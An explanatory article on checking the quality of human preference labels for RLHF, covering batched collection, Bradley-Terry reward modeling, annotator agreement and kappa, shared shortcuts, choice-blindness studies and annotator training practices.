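# Quality control of human preference labels collected on short deadlines

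## How are preference labels collected in rounds?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models on people's judgments of their responses. Developers use it for qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether an explanation is helpful or a refusal tactful. They pay annotators (also called labelers, raters or crowdworkers) to read responses and choose between them. A preference label records which response to a prompt one annotator judged better. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. They then train the language model itself, called the policy, to produce responses that score well.

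Developers often repeat the cycle of sampling responses from the policy, labeling them, training the reward model and updating the policy. Each repetition is a round, and the labels delivered in one round make up a batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a typical contract with a labeling company in which batches arrive weekly for about six weeks and the developer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. At that pace, a team has days to check the quality of a batch before the next one arrives. Teams mostly keep their methods for doing this private. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Two unusually detailed OpenAI papers from 2019 and 2020 therefore remain important sources on the subject.

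### One comparison, from prompt to training signal

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the later of these papers, describes models that summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One model's summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and includes a question about what to bring. Another omits how they met but mentions that this is his first date ever, that he will cycle there and that he is nervous. An annotator reads the post, compares two such summaries and picks one. The dataset then stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Annotators on this project also recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the formula that trained the reward model used only the direction of the choice.

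Both responses often come from the same policy, which produces different text each time because sampling is random. A developer can also show more than two. In the earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four responses, so that each long prompt they read yielded more comparisons. Either way, the label is relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen response can be wrong, as long as it is less wrong than the alternative.

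To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives one summary 1.2 and the other 0.4. The margin is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring summary 69% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable, by minimizing the negative logarithm of each choice's predicted probability. If the annotator chose the higher-scoring summary, this loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, and the update widens the margin a little. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, and the update narrows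 the margin. This second update is about 2.2 times as strong because the slope of the loss is 0.69 instead of 0.31. A label that contradicts the reward model's prediction therefore changes the model more than one that agrees with it, even if the label is wrong.

The formula also rests on an assumption about human error. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive it by supposing that an annotator perceives the quality of each response with some random error, and picks whichever seems better. The logistic formula results if those errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a roughly bell-shaped curve. Annotators would then often pick the lower-scoring response when the scores are close and rarely when they are far apart: 31% of the time at a margin of 0.8, and about 5% at a margin of 3. But careless annotators who have not read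 the responses err just as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in 2017 by assuming that annotators answer completely at random in 10% of cases. Half of those answers are correct by chance, so under that assumption the rate of reversed labels never falls below 5%, however obvious the pair.

Once trained, the reward model stands in for the annotators. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is not quite the whole reward. Both OpenAI papers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

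R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this expression, x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy, π₀ the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. With the weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, a response that has become ten times as likely under the policy loses about 0.12 points. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. This matters because the reward model scores far more responses than annotators do. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on 2 million responses with at most 60,000 labels, or about 33 responses per label. If the reward model learns an error from a wrong label, it can repeat that error on many responses that no annotator will read.

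### Offline, online and batched collection

In offline collection, the developer gathers all the labels once, on responses from the starting model, before training the policy. In online collection, annotators keep labeling while the policy changes. In batched collection, annotators label a batch, and the developer trains the reward model, holds it fixed while training the policy, then samples new responses and repeats the process. Papers name these methods differently. Stiennon and colleagues called their batched procedure "offline", and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "batch-online" for training in which the policy changes between rounds but each round uses a fixed dataset.

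The online system of Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with annotators at any time, paused policy training whenever labels fell behind schedule, and retrained the reward model 19 times. Checking labels at that speed was hard enough that the team planned to collect them in batches from then on.

Researchers normally add each new batch of labels to the earlier ones. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) writes this as D_{t+1} = D_t ∪ {new labels}, where D_t is the dataset in round t. Stiennon and colleagues did the same, but less regularly. They trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons and their second on about 41,900, including all of the first set.

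Fresh labels are useful because a reward model is accurate only on the kind of response it was trained on, and training the policy moves its responses away from that kind. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses may not fix this. Reward scores can keep rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls.

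How much fresh labels help depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues compared online with offline collection at 60,000 labels, annotators preferred the online policy's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, they found no clear difference. These comparisons used very few training runs, and they warned that the online advantage on an automatic measure of summary quality could be largely noise. However, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reviews the literature and reports that most studies favour methods that collect new preferences as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues offer a cheaper alternative that needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old labels but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would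 be likely to produce. This beat standard training in their tests on summaries and chatbot responses, although such weighting generally makes estimates more variable.

### Why these labels are hard to check

Someone who buys labels for photographs can usually check them by looking. If an annotator has marked a dog as a cat, few people will dispute the mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places labeling tasks on a scale. Tasks with one correct answer, such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, are at one end. Image classification is in the middle, because guidelines settle most cases but some pictures are ambiguous. Judgments such as whether a remark is sexist are at the other end, because people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

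Preference labels vary widely in how easily they can be checked. The choice may be nearly as easy to check as an image label such as "dog" if only one response gets a date right, but it is harder to check if both are accurate and one is warmer. The way developers gather pairs also makes hard cases common. Ziegler and colleagues observed that two responses from one policy are often similar, and that their comparisons therefore had no unambiguous right answer. They often disagreed with each other, even though they shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent.

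So developers have to infer the quality of labels from other evidence. They can give the same item to several annotators and compare the answers, as Stiennon and colleagues did with 10–20% of each annotator's questions. They can compare labels with answers they trust, though a trusted answer to a question of taste is still somebody's judgment. Or they can train a model on the labels and see how it behaves, which tests what they care about but gives results only after the labels have been used.

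### Carelessness, interpretation and preference

When two annotators choose differently, one of them may have been tired, hurried, or not reading to the end. They may have interpreted the instructions differently. Or they may have understood the task in the same way, read both responses closely, and preferred different ones. The recorded labels look identical in all three cases, but the cases need different handling. A developer can discard careless work and rewrite ambiguous instructions, but discarding a sincere minority view loses information about the people who will use the model.

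Instructions leave more room for interpretation than the people who write them tend to expect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator can be consistent, so asking the same person the same question twice will not expose the problem. Longer instructions do not always solve it. Kraus and Kroll recount a study in which researchers defined violence on television so closely that their annotators agreed very well, but the researchers ended up putting a programme of funny home videos in the same class as a crime series.

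*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair of responses, and sorted the disagreements by apparent cause. A disagreement could have several causes. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a response of 356 words and one of 53. Vague prompts played a part in 20% and 22%. For instance, when a user told the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described such a server and the other printed its command prompt. Mistakes in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. The paper concludes that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotator error.

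That conclusion is probably too strong. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses without asking the annotators, and none of their ten categories covers annotators who weren't paying attention. A careless click on a pair that differs in length would look just like a preference about length. The study does show that sincere annotators had plenty to disagree about in these pairs, so minority labels can't all be treated as mistakes.

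Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators must rate even a routine greeting, about which they may have no view. Similarly, if two replies are nearly identical and there is no "tie" button, even an honest annotator's label is close to random.

### Random noise and systematic error

Random noise consists of label errors unrelated to the content of the responses. For example, an annotator who accidentally presses the wrong button on one pair in twenty adds random noise at a flip rate (ε) of 5%. These errors don't systematically favor one kind of response, so they tend to cancel out with enough labels.

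Systematic errors are label errors that favour some feature of the responses regardless of quality. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, told annotators to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, and their trained policies ended up copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that some annotators were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, since a sentence lifted from an article is usually true. They could not confirm this, and copying may also have spread because it was the easiest way for a model to be accurate. If the suspicion is right, more labels from the same people would have reinforced the shortcut in the reward model, and comparing annotators would not have revealed it, because those using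 the same shortcut would have agreed with one another.

Carelessness can cause random or systematic error. A hurried annotator might click at random, which adds noise, or always choose the longer response, which adds systematic error but looks more consistent than random clicking. Misread instructions usually cause systematic error, because the annotator applies the same wrong criterion to every pair. A real difference of preference is not an error, but it can have the same effect if the annotators share tastes that differ from those of the people the model is meant to serve.

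## How often do annotators agree, and what does agreement show?

Two people who compare the same pair of responses typically pick the same one 70% to 77% of the time, whereas random clicking would give 50%. These rates have changed little, despite large changes in tasks and models. OpenAI's annotators agreed on 72% of comparisons between Reddit summaries in 2020, and experts comparing long research reports agreed on 71% in 2026. Agreement can be calculated without trusted answers, but it falls when annotators are careless, the responses are close in quality or tastes differ, and it rises when annotators take the same shortcuts.

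### Reported rates

The oldest figures come from the online project at OpenAI, in which Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five annotators each. Two of the paper's authors later each answered the same 100 of these questions. Each question offered four responses, so random agreement would be 25%. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which authors agreed with annotators, but the appendix, which has the full breakdown, gives them as the rates at which annotators agreed with one another. The table below follows the appendix.

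Stiennon and colleagues made the same kinds of comparison a year later, with two options instead of four. WebGPT (2021), another OpenAI project, answered questions by searching the web, and its annotators spent about ten minutes on each comparison. InstructGPT (2022), also from OpenAI, was a general instruction-following model whose annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time. Also in 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons, but suspected that this sample was unrepresentative.

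Newer figures come from papers on other subjects. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a group of AI annotators. The largest recent sample is in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared people's judgments with their own three days later, on replies from assistants that store information about the user. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) compared online participants' choices with HH-RLHF's existing labels.

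| Year | Source or project | Task | Options | Who was compared | Agreement | Kappa if options are balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (history) | Ziegler and colleagues | Cheerful story continuations | 4 | Two annotators | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2019 (history) | Ziegler and colleagues | Cheerful story continuations | 4 | Author and annotator | 44% | 0.25 |
| 2019 (history) | Ziegler and colleagues | Cheerful story continuations | 4 | Two authors | 62% | 0.49 |
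| 2019 (history) | Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 4 | Two annotators | 46% | 0.28 |
| 2019 (history) | Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 4 | Author and annotator | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2019 (history) | Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 4 | Two authors | 61% | 0.48 |
| 2020 (history) | Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries, training data | 2 | Two annotators | 72% | 0.44 |
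| 2020 (history) | Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries from one model | 2 | Researcher and annotator | 77% | 0.54 |
| 2020 (history) | Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries from one model | 2 | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2021 (history) | WebGPT | Long answers with references | 2 and a tie | Two annotators | 73% | about 0.46 |
| 2021 (history) | WebGPT | Long answers with references | 2 and a tie | Researcher and annotator | 74% | about 0.48 |
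| 2022 (history) | InstructGPT | General instructions | 2, within rankings | Two annotators who produced training data | 73% | 0.45 |
| 2022 (history) | InstructGPT | General instructions | 2, within rankings | Two annotators who did not | 77% | 0.55 |
| 2022 (history) | HH-RLHF | Conversation | 2 | Researcher and crowdworker | about 63% | 0.26 |
| 2024 | Yan and colleagues | Preference data | not stated | Domain expert and annotator | about 70% | – |
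| 2026 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | 2 | Two experts | 71% | 0.43 |
| 2026 | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Replies that use stored information | 5-point scale | The same person, three days apart | 68% | – |
| 2026 | Wu | Conversation (HH-RLHF pairs) | 2 | Online participant and existing label | 56% | 0.12 |

The teams also counted agreement in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues left out any comparison in which either person was indifferent. WebGPT kept ties and counted half an agreement when one person marked a tie and the other picked an answer. HH-RLHF left out comparisons in which the crowdworker gave the weakest preference available. Dropping ties and weak preferences removes many of the pairs that people find hardest, so it can raise the agreement rate without anyone labeling better. In *Memory-Aware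 Reward Modeling*, for example, participants repeated 68% of their choices overall, but 74% of those they had first marked "much better". Differences of a few points between rows are therefore weak evidence that one group worked more carefully than another.

### Correcting for chance

Kappa is the standard way to make rates with different numbers of options comparable. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two people achieved:

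κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement rate and C is the rate expected if each person answered at random but kept their usual mix of answers. Researchers use Cohen's kappa for two annotators and Fleiss' kappa for larger groups. If annotators choose every option equally often, C is 50% for two options and 25% for four. The researchers in Stiennon et al., who agreed 73% of the time on two options, then score (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.46. Those in Ziegler et al. (2019), who agreed 62% of the time on four, score (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.49. After the correction, the Ziegler group agreed at least as well as the Stiennon group, although its raw rate was 11 percentage points lower.

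The raw rate can be badly misleading, even within one task, when annotators choose one option much more often than the other. Suppose two annotators click without reading, and each independently chooses the left-hand response 80% of the time. Both choose left on 64% of pairs and right on 4%, so they agree 68% of the time, a rate similar to those in the table. Their expected agreement is also 68%, so kappa is 0.

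*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when an assistant should use what it remembers about a person's preferences, had two annotators check its materials. They agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a preference applied to a situation, with a kappa of 0.985. On another check they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because they approved almost everything. Two people who each reject a random 1% of items will agree on about 98% of them even if they never reject the same one. *PairPref* points out that such a rate shows agreement about the common answer but leaves open whether the annotators agree about the exceptions.

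This problem affects ordinary preference labels less if the developer shuffles which response appears on the left. The two positions should then win about equally often, and if the order is shuffled separately for each annotator, a preference for one side pulls agreement towards 50%. The problem matters more for the extra questions that developers often attach to a comparison, such as whether a response is unsafe, because nearly all the answers may be "no". Kappa also cannot correct for habits that depend on the content of the responses. Two annotators who always choose the longer response will agree on every pair, and if the longer response appears equally often on each side, their kappa is 1.

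### From agreement to accuracy

A simple model turns the agreement rate into an estimate of how often labels are wrong. Assume that each pair has one correct choice and that every annotator finds it with the same probability, a. Assume also that their mistakes are independent, so that one annotator's error makes another's no more likely. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

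A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a and taking the solution above one half gives a = ½(1 + √(2A − 1)). Stiennon and colleagues measured 72% agreement, which makes √(2A − 1) about 0.66 and a about 0.83. The flip rate (ε) is therefore about 17%, which is lower than the 28% disagreement rate because two people disagree when only one of them is wrong.

The same arithmetic gives a higher flip rate for HH-RLHF. If the researchers erred as often as the crowdworkers, 63% agreement implies that each was right about 75% of the time, a flip rate near 25%. If the researchers were more accurate than that, the crowdworkers must have been less accurate. Wu infers only 10–15% baseline noise from the same 63%, which is too low under this model.

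The model also predicts what happens when three annotators vote. Their majority is correct if all three are right or exactly two are:

a³ + 3a²(1 − a) ≈ 0.92

A researcher who is also right 83% of the time would agree with that majority about 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared items to test this on part of their training data, where a single annotator agreed with researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. On summaries from one of their smaller models, agreement rose from 78% for one annotator to 84% (standard error about 3 points) for a vote of three or more. They still usually collected one label per comparison, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

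The measured rise in agreement with researchers after voting closely matches the prediction and rules out an extreme alternative explanation of the 72%, in which annotators never make mistakes on 44% of pairs and everyone, researchers included, chooses at random on the other 56%. That would also produce 72% agreement (0.44 + 0.56/2), but the majority of three random choices is itself random, so voting would leave agreement with researchers at 72%.

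A mixture of toss-ups and clearer pairs is still possible. Under the same assumptions, a rise to 77% would fit a dataset in which about 19% of pairs are toss-ups and annotators get 87% of the rest right. A rise to 75% would mean about 40% toss-ups and 93% accuracy on the rest. So a sampling error of a couple of points could considerably change the estimated share of toss-ups, and with it the estimated value of paying for second and third labels.

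Three labels per pair cannot distinguish the independent-error model from the toss-up account unless the researcher's answer is added as a fourth. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, the three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. Given their 71.4% pairwise agreement, both accounts predict 57%, because with three labels and two options the pairwise rate determines the share of unanimous pairs, whatever causes the disagreement. To distinguish the accounts from shared items alone, a developer needs at least four annotators on some of those items.

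The model's assumptions are all doubtful for preference labels. Annotators differ in skill, and pairs differ in difficulty. Mistakes are not independent if people use the same shortcut. The assumption of one correct choice matters most, because voting cannot show whether it is true. Suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 83% of people sincerely prefer one response and 17% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random would agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three would agree with a randomly chosen researcher 78% of the time. The error model gives the same numbers. Voting favours the more common view, which improves the label only if the minority was mistaken.

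A reward model may be able to predict an annotator's choices more often than two annotators agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls its 71.4% human agreement rate a practical upper bound, and concludes that the remaining errors of its own system, which was 65.7% accurate, come largely from ambiguous pairs. That holds if disagreements are toss-ups. Under the independent-error model, however, a system that always gave the correct choice would match an individual expert's label about 83% of the time, because only the expert would make mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on summaries from one model, two annotators agreed 69% of the time, but a vote of other annotators matched an individual's choice 74% of the time, so a reward model stuck at 70% accuracy may still be able to improve.

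### Agreement on close pairs

Much of the variation in agreement comes from how hard the pairs are to compare. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement rates from about 65%, for their least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for their most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two varied samples from the same trained policy, and the easiest were between a model's summary and one by the person who wrote the post. Researchers' agreement also fell, from about 80% on the easy comparisons to about 65% on the hard ones. Since these researchers designed the task, carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

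In one example, two summaries of the same post divided annotators. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for a dress, because her mother left when she was 14 and she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary mentions both problems but wrongly says she is unsure whether to try on dresses. The other says only that she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four annotators chose the first summary and three the second. The researchers picked this pair from ten contested ones because it clearly shows the conflict between accuracy and coverage. The instructions listed both qualities but gave no firm rule for weighing them against each other.

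The Bradley-Terry model quantifies this prediction. If a reward model's scores accurately reflect people's preferences, two annotators should agree about 57% of the time when the scores of two responses differ by 0.8, and about 91% of the time when they differ by 3. When the scores are equal, annotators should agree half the time, however carefully they read.

Agreement rates are hard to compare between rounds because annotators agree less often on close pairs, and the share of close pairs can change. Training makes a policy's responses more alike in quality, and perhaps in style, so a later batch may contain more of them. Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators agreed on 71% of pairs from their larger model before reinforcement learning and 60% after it. The second figure has a standard error of 6 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction fits their other results.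 A developer who sees agreement fall from one week to the next could easily blame the annotators when the pairs have changed. Including some pairs of a fixed kind in every batch would help distinguish the two causes.

Agreement can also rise with little improvement in individual judgment. Researchers on the same project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can improve labels by correcting misreadings, but it also means the answers are no longer independent, so the formula above can't be used to convert agreement into accuracy.

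### Shared shortcuts

The 2019 results contain a sign that annotators may have agreed on the wrong criterion. If authors and annotators were looking for the same thing and differed only in how many random mistakes they made, the agreement between the groups would follow from the agreement within each:

κ(between) = √(κ(annotators) × κ(authors))

This holds for four options if wrong choices fall evenly on the other three responses. For the cheerful story continuations, the figures from Ziegler and colleagues give √(0.17 × 0.49), or about 0.29, which corresponds to a raw agreement rate of 47%. They measured 44% agreement between authors and annotators, with a standard error of 5 points, so independent mistakes explain the result well. For the Reddit summaries, the formula predicts about 52%, but they measured 38%, with the same standard error. This was lower than the agreement within either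 group.

Random errors would not normally produce that pattern. It suggests that the annotators shared a criterion that the authors did not, and it appears on the task where the researchers suspected annotators of using copying as a quick test of accuracy. The evidence is modest because it rests on 100 questions and two authors. Those questions also used summaries from the starting model, which copied less than the trained policies did, so the shared criterion may have been something other than copying. Still, the annotators agreed with one another more often on summaries (46%) than on story continuations (38%), so their agreement rates alone would have made the summary labels look better.

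Another result from InstructGPT should make people cautious about ranking annotators by agreement. Its developers screened the annotators who produced the training data, partly for their ability to spot harmful responses, and hired a second group from the same companies without the screening test. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the higher rate doesn't show that the unscreened annotators were better judges, because they may have seen easier pairs or been more alike in their views.

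Both OpenAI teams compared annotators with researchers, which is a stronger check than comparing annotators with each other. But it has a similar weakness, because researchers have shortcuts and tastes too. In 2020, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a set where researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the annotators had learned what the researchers wanted, but it doesn't show whether Reddit users would have preferred the same summaries.

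Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction, instead of choosing between summaries. Two annotators who would pick different summaries because they disagree about which flaw matters most might still agree that both flaws are real. This agreement would be easier to interpret, because a false claim or a missing fact can be checked against the source text. The written answers would also show which criterion each annotator had applied, but they take longer to give than a click.

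### Honest differences and unstable choices

How often sincere annotators disagree depends partly on the topic. The experts who compared research reports reached a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.48 on science and technology, but only 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. With balanced options, those figures correspond to agreement rates between about 67% and 75%. All the experts came from the same pool of 16, so the lower agreement on the arts seems more likely to reflect the subject than less careful work. Experts can check a legal claim against a statute, but they mostly have nothing comparable for checking a judgment about a painting. A developer who set one minimum agreement rate for every topic would discard more labels on the arts even if the experts had worked equally hard on them.

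Asking the same person again can help separate taste from noise, because a settled taste should produce the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". If a person's two answers are independent and each matches a stable preference with the same probability, 68% repetition means that each answer matches it about 80% of the time. About one answer in five would then go against the person's own usual preference, separate from any disagreement between people.

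With only 75 comparisons, the standard error is at least 5 points, and the gap between strong and weak preferences could be chance. The task was also unusual, since participants judged how assistants used stored information about the user. Even so, the result suggests that not every disagreement between annotators reflects differences in taste. Some people in the minority on a given pair might have joined the majority if asked on another day. The check takes little work, although it misses consistent misreadings of the instructions.

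### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

Wu tested how firmly annotators hold their choices by secretly changing those choices, a method adapted from psychology called choice blindness. In the original version, researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made.

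In Wu's version, 50 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, the website showed one response, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked for a written justification. On four of the 20 trials, it showed the response the participant had rejected. It did not show the other response or say whether the displayed one had been A or B. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% went unreported (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none.

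In one trial, a participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The website then displayed the rejected response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this response for providing "specific and accurate information" and repeated one of its claims.

The headline figure probably overstates how often people adopted the swapped choice. Language models classified the written justifications by which response they described, and the results were checked manually. Only 21% of the 200 justifications clearly drew on the swapped response. Another 34.5% drew on the response the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that these people remembered it or at least had not absorbed the replacement. Another 35.5% were too vague to assign, such as "Good response. I like it". In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the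 switch, and nine who had reported nothing during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed the switch but assumed it was a website error, or thought it wasn't worth complaining about on a short paid task.

The 200 trials also provide less information than 200 independent trials would, because each participant contributed four swaps and someone who misses one is likely to miss others. An interval that treats the trials as independent is therefore too narrow. Wu acknowledges that professional annotators may behave differently and that many labeling platforms keep both responses on the screen.

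The experiment's main limit as evidence about ordinary labeling is that the switch happened after participants had chosen. In normal work, the software records the annotator's selection and nobody replaces it. A person can read two responses carefully, make a sound judgment and forget the details a few seconds later, particularly when the text is unfamiliar and the stakes are low. The experiment therefore shows that annotators are unreliable at recognizing their own labels, but not that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary, or even that participants would have chosen differently if asked again. If a software fault reversed some recorded choices, a developer could not count on annotators to notice when reviewing their work. Written reasons collected afterward are also weak evidence, since people can supply plausible ones for a choice they did not make.

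In Wu's study, participants' original choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, closer to chance than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. The pairs and the people differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. If the new participants and the original crowdworkers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 56.1% agreement would mean that each group was right only about two-thirds of the time.

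## How are annotators trained and calibrated?

Developers usually train annotators by giving them practice pairs, comparing their answers with the researchers' and discussing the differences. This helps when annotators have read the instructions differently, but it does little for those who lack the knowledge to judge a response, and it can hide real differences of taste. Most published accounts describe what a team did without comparing trained annotators with untrained ones, so it is hard to tell how much each step contributes.

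### The summarization project, step by step

Stiennon and colleagues designed their procedure in response to the 2019 project, whose annotators had favoured summaries that the researchers thought poor. Before drafting instructions for a large group of annotators, they compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers told annotators that they would learn to trade these off through practice and feedback, so the written criteria were incomplete without the training.

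The researchers recruited annotators through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. The recruits did paid practice on a common set of summaries. After some of the comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who met minimum levels of speed and agreement with the researchers' choices. They paid by the hour, so annotators earned nothing extra by rushing.

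Once they had qualified, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, because someone who has just read a post can fill in the gaps of a vague summary without noticing them. They then read the post and compared the summaries.

Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The team used agreement on these questions as a crude measure of quality and showed annotators cases where they had disagreed. Shared questions reduce the number of pairs a team can cover. If 15 of every 100 labels go to shared questions and five annotators answer each question, the 100 labels cover 88 different pairs. Annotators could also discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room, ask questions during office hours and occasionally go over disagreements with a researcher on a video call.

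The researchers sometimes labeled comparisons themselves, partly to interpret each annotator's confidence ratings. For each annotator, they found the confidence level above which they expected the annotator to agree with them 80% of the time. That threshold might be mild confidence for one annotator and near certainty for another. When choosing between reward models, the researchers tested them only on labels above each annotator's threshold.

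Annotators' criteria can also shift after training. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human-written summaries and the starting model's summaries in most batches, and tracked how often annotators preferred the human-written ones. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check can detect a large shift across the whole group, but with 400 such comparisons per batch, chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 percentage points between two batches. It would also miss two annotators drifting in opposite directions, or a new habit that affected only how annotators judged the latest policy's responses.

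### Trials and screening at OpenAI

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave recruits a video, detailed written instructions and a paid trial of a few hours, then checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons that they assigned to every annotator, which makes annotators easier to compare because nobody gets an easier set. At the project's average of ten minutes per comparison, 100 comparisons take about 17 hours, so annotators must have done most of them after the trial. Even with 100 comparisons, an annotator's rate of agreement with the researchers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

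Training each contractor carefully mattered because the top five supplied about half of the project's data. A misreading by one of them could have affected roughly a tenth of the labels.

Nakano and colleagues also broke the judgment into smaller steps. Annotators rated the trustworthiness of an answer's references, marked how well the references supported each claim, and compared the answers on narrower qualities before giving an overall verdict. For most of the project, annotators had to complete the full procedure only 10% of the time. The team also surveyed annotators about whether they had found any shortcuts for working faster. Asking directly can uncover habits that agreement rates can't show, but it relies on annotators being candid.

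InstructGPT's developers put more weight on selection. Their screening test asked candidates to flag sensitive text, rank responses and write replies to delicate prompts. The approximate cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on the first two tasks and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third. The developers also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Successful candidates then went through onboarding and could ask questions in a chat room. The unscreened group had a slightly higher agreement rate and ranked the models similarly, so screening may have made little difference to ordinary comparisons. It could still have helped with sensitive material, which was its main purpose.

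### Entry tests in recent projects

For several recent datasets, annotators practiced and had to reach a formal pass mark. For the Polish preference data in *PLLuM* (2025), annotators rated and ranked 100 samples that already had trusted labels. They received individual reports and attended group debriefings, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough moved on to real annotation. About 40% of the annotators were the project's own researchers and trained specialists, which probably made it easier to provide expert feedback.

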